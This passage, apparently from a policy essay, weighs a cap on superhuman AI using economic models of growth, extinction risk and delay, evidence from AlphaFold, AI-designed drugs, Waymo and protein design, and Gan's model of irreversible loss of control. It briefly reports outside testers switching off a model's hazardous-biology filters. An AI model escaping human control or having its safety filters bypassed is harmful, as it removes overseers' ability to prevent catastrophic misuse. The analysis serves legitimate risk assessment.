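The planners in these models know how risky the AI is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead consider a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and people learn only over time whether it is.

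In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage in each industry that uses the technology would be one to five times the industry's output, and half of those industries couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

A new technology that improves faster than the old one but could cause damage is best adopted gradually. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60. The more promising technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit comes far in the future, so a short delay hardly reduces it.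 The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

This is a good argument for caution with technologies people are already trying out, but a weaker one for a cap on superhuman AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. But waiting 20 years without building a superhuman AI would not show whether one would seize power. People would have to learn that from weaker systems, as Barnett argues, or from alignment research. The model also covers misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people alive to respond. It fits best with a policy the paper discusses, which is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it looks safe and let other industries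 use it.

### What a point of risk is worth in money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

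Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade, even without counting future generations. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

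Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so the 15.8% figure is too high. The model seems to compare the value of a person's whole remaining life with one year of spending instead of ten. The reduction would be worth at most about 4% of GDP a year, and only if spending that much were enough to achieve it.

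The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this model, and it can be used to judge roughly whether a cap is worth its cost. A cap that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth up to $100,000 in lost income to an average American. Whether it would cost them that much depends on how fast AI would make the economy grow without the cap.

### How fast the economy might grow

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds forecasts for the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted about 1.5 extra points a year, according to Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. In Anton Korinek's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year. Davidson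 (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth above 30% a year "explosive".

The table shows what these rates would mean for an American who starts with the average $85,000 and would otherwise see 2% growth.

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Extra income over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.07% | $4,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | $83,000 |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 18% | $1.4 million |
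| Explosive growth | 30% | $3.8 million |

If Goldman Sachs is right, a ten-year cap that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth more than all of that decade's extra income, though people would be somewhat poorer afterwards. The dollar amounts in the last two rows exaggerate the gain, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. With a gamma of 2, a decade of explosive growth would make an average American 14 times richer but raise their yearly wellbeing by only about 15%.

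*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, it covered 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with usual official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%. In a rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. The survey closed in February 2026, before the evidence of faster AI progress that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines, so the rapid scenario now deserves more weight than the respondents gave it.

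The economists kept to 3.5% even when told to assume very capable AI, so their doubts are mostly about its economic effects rather than the technology. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Sceptics point to slow adoption, regulation and physical bottlenecks. When AI makes some work nearly free, the work it can't do becomes a larger share of the economy and limits total growth.

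People who expect explosive growth think AI could do both production and research, so a richer economy would pay for more AI systems to do research, and their ideas would make it richer still. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that their model produces explosive growth more easily than they had expected. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but warn against high confidence.

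AI capped at human level might meet that condition. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the economic value of superhuman abilities as a separate open question. Much of the boom that the optimists expect might happen under Plan A anyway, and there would be little boom to lose if the survey's economists are right. Income losses would be largest under a cap that stopped AI well short of human level, such as the one in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues.

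### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people pay for something, which can be far less than what it is worth to them. When HIV treatment became far cheaper, treating each patient added less to GDP but still kept them alive. A free AI doctor might save thousands of lives and barely affect GDP. Economists call the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay consumer surplus. Cunningham's list of forecasts has a column for it, where the entry for Goldman Sachs is "not discussed". Growth figures could therefore greatly understate the benefits forgone under a cap, especially in medicine and education.

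GDP also doesn't measure how income is divided. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues describe a model of Korinek's in which growth exceeds 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. Most people would then gain much less than the average from uncapped AI, and some would lose.

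The poor have the most to gain from extra income, if they receive it. An extra $1,000 a year does 28 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $40,000 if gamma is 1, and about 820 times as much if gamma is 2. A high gamma is usually an argument for caution because it makes extra income nearly worthless to people who are already comfortable, but it also makes that income extremely valuable to the poor.

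Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. By his formula at gamma 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth, and someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4%. But the formula gives absurd results for the very poor. It assigns zero wellbeing to anyone consuming about $5,700 a year and negative wellbeing to anyone consuming less, which would mean that a large part of humanity is better off dead. It therefore can't be used to work out how much risk the people who most need growth should accept. Rich countries could also relieve much of this poverty with money they already have, and their failure to do so is a reason to doubt that they would share the gains from superhuman AI.

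### Longer lives or higher incomes

Jones's second model can also be used to compare the two benefits when AI is delayed, which is closer to a temporary cap than his choice between AI now and never. The table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk a one-year delay would have to remove to be worthwhile, assuming 2% growth and no medical progress during the wait.

| What the AI would bring | Gamma 1 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 |
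|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Half the death rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Longer lives are worth more than higher incomes unless gamma is close to 1. The value of longer lives is the same in every column, because a year's wait means an extra half a percent of people die, however much the survivors value money. The value of faster growth falls by almost three-quarters as gamma rises from 1 to 2. These figures are for people with an average American's income. For someone in a very poor country, higher incomes could easily be worth more than longer lives.

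At gamma 2, a ten-year cap would have to reduce extinction risk by about 1.6 percentage points to make up for the lost growth alone, and by 4.6 points to make up for the longer lives forgone alone. Under Plan A both figures would be lower, because human-level AI would speed up growth and medical research during the cap.

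## Whether narrow systems match general ones in science and medicine

How much a cap would delay progress in medicine depends on what AI below the cap can do in a laboratory. Biologists have used some narrow tools long enough for economists to measure their effect, and in 2026 general models began doing several of the same jobs.

### AlphaFold and the research that followed

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, biologists have found the shapes of about 130,000 of the hundreds of millions of known proteins.

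Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, helped by comparisons with related proteins. In a contest held every two years, programs predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winner's average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, which is about as accurate as an experiment. AlphaFold 2 needed decades of experimental results to learn from, which would have cost about $13 billion at $100,000 each.

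DeepMind put 365,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein treat the release as a natural experiment. Only 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold mostly added to what biologists knew about the other 92%. Basic research on those proteins then rose by 15–40% relative to research on the 8%. Early drug research, in which chemists test whether possible drugs stick to a protein, showed no such rise within three years. That result is noisy and excludes research that drug companies keep private.

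The 15–40% doesn't mean total research grew by that much. If biologists had been writing 100 papers on each group and moved ten from one to the other, the gap would be 110 to 90, or 22%, with no increase in total research.

Biologists still determine about as many new protein structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold, and they often use its prediction as a first draft. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that over half of new structures for proteins unlike any already solved now start from an AlphaFold prediction.

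*Impacts of AI in science* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025), a commissioned study that acknowledges Google DeepMind's support, is more favourable. It found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article. Work building on AlphaFold was also 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent, though other leading methods in biology did about as well. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights another of the lab's results, that AlphaFold's users submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. This is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless those users were already unusually productive. They probably were, since Hill and Stein cite separate research finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

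One discovery shows how much work AlphaFold leaves to people. Biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold supplied the shape of a sperm protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody knew. Pauli's team then guessed that Tmem81 and two other proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises, and ran experiments to confirm it.

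The evidence so far somewhat supports Barnett's prediction that AlphaFold will do much less for health than general agents could. Hill and Stein suspect that chemists need more basic research before they can use the new protein structures, and general agents might do that research faster. But the same evidence is also a reason to doubt that superhuman AI would transform medicine quickly, because a near-perfect answer to a 50-year-old problem left the next steps about as slow as before.

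### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used one set of AI programs to pick a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to generate molecules that might block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised phase 2a trial, an early trial meant mainly to check the drug's safety in patients.

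BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* (2025) reports on a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

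Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, though. The drug's measured advantage was 119 millilitres. Combining the margins of error that Xu and colleagues give for the two groups yields a plausible range of about −10 to 250 millilitres. The result is encouraging for a first trial of this size, but it is weak evidence that the drug works.

AI seems to have saved Insilico between one and a half and three years per drug candidate before trials begin. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the company says it now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. But according to the same article, no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

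The record since then is mixed. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit disappeared with longer follow-up. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase 3. Its designers had used physics simulations and machine learning to search for the molecule. They already had good reason to think the target was right, because in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that blocks it.

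Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trial results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded, far above the usual 52%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, compared with the usual 29%. If AI made no difference in phase 2, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

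This is roughly what one would expect if narrow tools are good at designing safe molecules but not much better than people at predicting which ones will help. Chemists have plenty of data on what makes a compound toxic, but there is far less on which biological processes cause a disease. Wrong guesses about those processes usually become apparent in phase 2.

### Driving, where a narrow system already saves lives

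Waymo's driverless cars may have the best safety record of any narrow system outside the laboratory. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself and chose which human drivers to compare with. Even so, its cars would have to be several times as dangerous as it reports for human drivers to be safer.

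Waymo's failures tend to involve unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A person with general knowledge would have understood immediately why the police were there.

Driving also shows that success in one narrow field would reduce total deaths only slightly. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Making every vehicle 82% less deadly would prevent about a million deaths, or 1.6% of the 62 million in the baseline calculation. Narrow tools would have to succeed in a great many fields for a cap on general AI to forfeit only a small part of the benefit.

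### General models start designing proteins

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, for example to block a molecule that causes inflammation. Until recently, designers relied on narrow tools such as RFdiffusion, a 2023 program that generates protein shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could also design binders, using only reasoning and code. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes that would allow this.

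The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. The rate was much higher, at 66–70%, when parts of existing antibodies were redesigned, but those antibodies already bound their targets.

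Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) had reported higher rates in August, with two Claude models finding binders for 14 of 15 targets. Finding binders for a single target had taken specialists weeks or months.

| Designer | Kind of system | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion (2023) | Narrow | 19% |
| Typical design campaign, by Anthropic's account | Specialists with their usual tools | 10–15% |
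| Claude (August 2026) | General | 22–35% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | General, with narrow helpers | 10.9% |

These rates come from different targets, some much harder than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that none of 90 designs for one very smooth protein was confirmed to bind. The table is therefore stronger evidence that general models have caught up with specialized ones than that either kind is ahead.

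OpenAI also compared its models with RFdiffusion on a computational benchmark for designing proteins that contain a specified structural feature. An internal OpenAI model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, RFdiffusion with 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 with slightly fewer than RFdiffusion. But RFdiffusion was three years old by then. Five weeks before OpenAI's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington and the chip company NVIDIA had released a successor, RFD4-Proteina. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational benchmarks. In a few days, one student used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme that works many times better than a previous version that took months. A fair comparison would test the newest general and narrow systems on the same targets.

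Adding a specialised ability to a general model can weaken its general knowledge. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained a general language model to predict protein shapes by calling on a specialised component. Its score on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers.

### Mathematics, where the general models won

General models have caught up with narrow ones in competition mathematics, a field that seems ideal for narrow tools because a computer can check every step of a proof and no lab experiments are needed. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which it had built only for mathematics, on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three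 days. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

By late 2026 general models were proving results that professional mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

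General ability probably helped because a research proof can draw on ideas from several fields, and someone has to think of the intermediate steps before a computer can check them. But companies put far more money and computing power into general models than into provers, so the comparison wasn't even. A narrow tool was also still essential, since OpenAI used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the result.

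The models that found the proofs did something no human had managed, but they are not better than people at nearly everything, so a cap on general ability wouldn't necessarily prohibit them. That would depend on how the law measured ability, and a limit on training computation could easily prohibit them.

### Agents that suggest what to test

Some AI systems have begun to suggest research questions as well as work on ones people give them, such as how to design a binder or prove a conjecture. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) linked several agents based on general language models to read papers, propose experiments and analyse the data. The system looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris and, after a round of tests, suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used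 in Japan. People did the laboratory work and found that ripasudil increased the clearing in cells in a dish. Clinical trials would be needed to find out whether it preserves sight.

Narrow models can also suggest targets. Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity data from millions of cells, can simulate what happens when a gene is deleted. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how researchers used it to pick targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and then found experimental support for them. But the researchers had already chosen the disease and decided what counted as improvement. Robin did more of the reasoning, but people also chose the disease it worked on.

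### What makes a task suit a narrow tool

Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* attributes AlphaFold's success to the kind of problem it solves. Working out protein shapes was a bottleneck for the whole field, and the problem had a huge number of possible answers and good data to train on. It also helps if the question stays the same and people can check the answer quickly.

| Task | Data to learn from | Time to check an answer | Does the question stay the same? |
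|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Over 100,000 solved examples | Months by experiment | Yes |
| Designing a binder | Plentiful | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Driving | Hundreds of millions of miles | Seconds | Mostly |
| Proving a stated conjecture | Many published proofs | Hours or days, by computer | Yes |
| Choosing what to attack in a disease | Few ideas tested in people | Years | Partly |
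| Deciding which problem is worth solving | Very little | Often decades | No |

The table is a guide to where narrow tools can work, though general models may still beat them there, as in mathematics. Narrow tools have done least in the areas covered by the last two rows, where a mistake also wastes the most time.

General models also face the shortage of data in those rows. They can combine evidence from papers, genetics and failed trials, which a protein model can't do, and that should help. But if nobody has run the experiment that would show what causes Alzheimer's disease, even a model trained on all the published research can only guess at the cause.

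### Testing whether narrow tools, or human-level AI, would be enough

A general model's success is not always an argument against a cap. Supporters of narrow tools claim that people could get most of the benefit without general agents. Plan A requires only the much weaker claim that general AI at about the level of the best human experts would be enough. GPT-6.2 designing proteins is evidence against the first claim and, if anything, for the second.

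To test the first, someone could give similar research groups the same narrow tools and the same budget, give half of them general agents as well, and then compare how many of each half's drugs succeed in phase 2, since that depends on having the right idea about the disease. If agents doubled the success rate from 29% to 58%, about 45 drugs in each half would probably be enough to show it. If they raised it only to 40%, it would take about 290 in each half. Either way, the answer would come years too late for a decision about a cap in 2027. Comparing how many binders each group designs would be much quicker, but it would test work that narrow tools already do well.

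Nobody can test the second claim directly without building the superhuman AI that a cap is meant to prevent. The best available substitute is to measure how much results improve as models below the cap become more capable. In binder design the gains look small. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives hit rates of 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 22.6% for the less capable Opus 4.8, and Opus succeeded on one important inflammation target where Mythos failed. Even a perfect designer would only reduce the laboratory tests needed for each hit from about four to one. In mathematics, by contrast, AI went from school contests to famous conjectures in two years. This fits Amodei's point that extra intelligence helps little when something else, such as experiments, is scarce.

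Drug development is somewhere between the two, and researchers could find out where fairly cheaply. They could ask successive models to predict phase 2 trial results before release, making sure that none of the models had seen them. If stronger models kept getting better at this, a superhuman one might spare patients many failed trials, and a cap would mean forgoing more benefit. If accuracy levelled off, the limit would probably be a lack of data, which capped AI and human researchers could collect.

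### Whether narrow tools need general models

AlphaFold 2 shows that people can build an excellent narrow tool without help from general AI, since DeepMind released it more than a year before ChatGPT. Many newer tools do rely on general models. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate a large library of problems into the formal language that AlphaProof trained on. Waymo says that part of its driving system uses Gemini's knowledge of the world to handle rare events, such as a burning car. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small version of the general model GPT-4o that OpenAI then trained mostly on protein sequences. The model redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, and markers of that change rose more than 50-fold in the laboratory.

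All of these tools depend on general models that already exist, so a cap that left those models in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, would not stop the development of such tools. A law that withdrew today's leading models would slow the development of narrow tools, even if it exempted the tools themselves.

The connection also makes it harder to keep the safe tools while banning the dangerous ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers switched off the model's filters for hazardous biology questions and found that it was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools. Anyone with unrestricted access to such a model could rebuild a narrow tool that regulators had banned.

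## How much risk a year of delay must remove

A cap is worthwhile only if the added safety outweighs the benefits that narrow tools and capped AI can't supply. Nobody knows how much a year of alignment research would reduce the risk, but we can work out how much it would have to reduce it to justify a year of delay.

Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch superintelligence gives a simple rule. Let r be the chance that a launch now would cause extinction, and b the chance each year that something else, such as nuclear war, causes it first. Binder assumes that a successful launch would protect humanity from those other dangers. Waiting another year then improves humanity's chances if:

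yearly fall in r > b × (1 − r)

The (1 − r) is there because a nuclear war during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded. If safety work removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to:

r = b / (b + g)

If AI risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year, people should launch the AI once its risk is down to about 1%.

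The rule also applies to people alive today if b is instead the share of them who die each year of causes that AI would prevent. At the baseline rate of 0.75%, they should launch once the risk falls to about 7%. Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form, but his assumed death rate of 2.5% raises the threshold to 19%.

Turning the rule around shows what safety research would have to achieve.

| Risk if AI launched now | Share a year's work must remove, for people alive today | Share it must remove, for humanity's survival |
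|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 10% |
| 4% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 0.03% |

If AI is very dangerous, research that removes even a small share of the risk justifies another year of delay. If Barnett is right that the risk is about 4%, research would have to remove nearly a fifth of it in that year. The middle column assumes that AI would prevent every death. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the figures in that column fall to about a quarter of their size.

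Delay may still be worthwhile even if it fails the test this year. Binder points out that waiting can lower the chance of survival at first but raise it in the long run, for example if researchers learn little until they have a better system to study.

Binder also concludes that publishing safety research can lead to a launch that comes too early. Suppose humanity should wait until the risk falls to 1%, but a government that fears losing a war would launch once it falls to 9%. A new technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead that government to launch at once, at eight times the risk humanity should accept. A cap that bound everyone would prevent this.

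### Why standing still is dangerous too

Binder's rule treats AI as harmless until the launch, but a cap at human level would leave very capable systems running. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever occurs, partly because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. They distinguish state risk, which accumulates as long as a dangerous technology exists, from transition risk, which comes with each new advance.

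Suppose one stage of AI development takes two years. The advances carry a 5% risk and the systems in use add 1% a year, for a total of about 7%. Spending four years on the same stage would raise the total to 9%. The slowdown would make people safer only if the two extra years of safety work cut that 9% by more than 22%, to below 7%.

The paper quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) includes an exception. Going faster increases transition risk if doubling the speed of experiments more than doubles the danger per month. This seems plausible for AI, since developers in a hurry have less time to test each model. But even then, the speed that minimises total risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

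Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprints the abstract of a later version, which says the safest rate of progress "may easily be high". New technology can protect people from older dangers, and richer societies will pay more for safety. This is a strong argument against stopping all technology forever, but a weaker one against a temporary cap on AI, which would let people keep developing vaccines and other protective technologies.

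In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite, that all the danger comes from developing the technology and none from using it, so stopping ends the danger at once. How much danger remains under a cap depends partly on which systems it leaves running. Plan A would run enormous numbers of AIs at about the level of human geniuses for roughly five years. If they carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, that would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk. The cap would have to make up for this as well as the deaths from delay. The treaty from Scher and colleagues would stop at weaker systems, so waiting would be safer.

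### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks whether a government could promise to keep both the monthly danger below a ceiling and the delay below a fixed limit. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

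At full speed, an AI company uses half its computing power to develop stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. At Gan's central figure, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% in a year. By Binder's rule, research that productive would make another year's wait worthwhile for people alive today as long as the risk was still above about 1.2%.

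The most important inputs are judgments rather than measurements. They come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which supposes that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a year's pause and chose the 8.3% to match. The model therefore shows what would follow if safety research worked this well, but it isn't evidence that it does.

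Gan sets a risk ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and a deadline of 12 months. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, but it must also develop the model in that time. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central figure assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

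In one plan that can work, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months and then follows the usual path of development, with every model arriving exactly a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have taken half of the total now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as the central figure. At exactly 69%, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

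The table shows what happens if research is as productive as the central figure.

| Plan | Delay | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over five years | Lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 12 months | 2% | 13% | All of it |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 12 months | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
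| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 7.5 months | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The 7.5-month plan involves the smallest loss of any plan of this kind that stays below the ceiling. Returning to the usual 5% after a year of learning would exceed the ceiling, though the total risk would be nearly the same. A monthly ceiling guarantees little by itself, because a risk just below it in every one of the 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

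### What the lost services leave out

Service value in this model depends on how good the AI is and how much computing power customers get, and doesn't include lives saved by medicine. In this model, abundant services later can also make up for having none now, which is why a company can serve nobody for 30 months and still lose only 13% over five years. Full-speed services over five years are worth nearly 14 times as much as over the first two, but a patient who dies in the second year never receives the later services.

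Learning first would also take away AI that people already use. Hospitals and laboratories would have no service from these companies for at least 7.5 months, whereas a cap that left existing models in use would not interrupt their work. Gan also considers a one-year pause in which customers keep their share of the computing power and only the share used to develop stronger models moves to safety. If this pause begins at the start of the period, a 15% risk remains.

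Deaths from a year's delay would still be small compared with the safety gain in this scenario. The reduction in risk needed to break even is at most 0.75 percentage points, and Gan's plans reduce the risk of losing control by more than 60 percentage points. Some people might survive a loss of control, but that would hardly change the result.

A starting risk of 75% is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the 12-month plan cut the danger in the same proportion as when it lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, about 0.6% would remain, so the year would still remove more than nine percentage points.

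The result depends much more on whether safety research works. If it achieves nothing, requiring companies to spend most of their computing power on customers and safety raises the risk by 5.4 points, because AI spends longer at each dangerous level. Making them use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points. Some people whom AI could have saved would also die during the delay.

Some of the safety gain may not require delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers shifting computing power from customers to safety and leaving development alone, so every model still arrives on time. In the same scenario, this cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. A delay should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what companies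 could remove without one. On these figures, a delay that cuts the risk from 75% to 8% would count as a gain of 43 percentage points instead of 67, still far above the break-even.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom wants to save the pause until the system exists, and the AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, pausing at the start is better. Waiting a year at that point adds less than two percentage points of risk, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and whatever researchers learn protects people from every later model.

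Pausing just before the final model would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month. From about month 16 of the 18, a month of waiting adds more risk than a month of ordinary safety research removes.

Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge also goes out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn at the start is lost, the best time for a year's pause is the ninth month. Even then, the risk of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% compared with 30% for pausing at once.

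This is a real problem for a pause at the last moment, but it depends on how dangerous a finished AI system is while people study it. Bostrom imagines researchers testing the system in confinement, but Gan's model doesn't separately account for confining a system or switching it off. If confinement works, a late pause is much safer than Gan's figures suggest. The same question matters for Plan A, whose ceiling is near the top of the range Gan studies, though Plan A allows years of safety work before AI reaches that ceiling.

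### The short delays proposed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals, published in August 2026, are much more modest than Plan A. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the strongest models. Another would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A third would let them use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The last would have outside experts estimate the existential risk from each company and would limit it to, for example, 1% a month. The group considers this last option the best if governments can do it competently.

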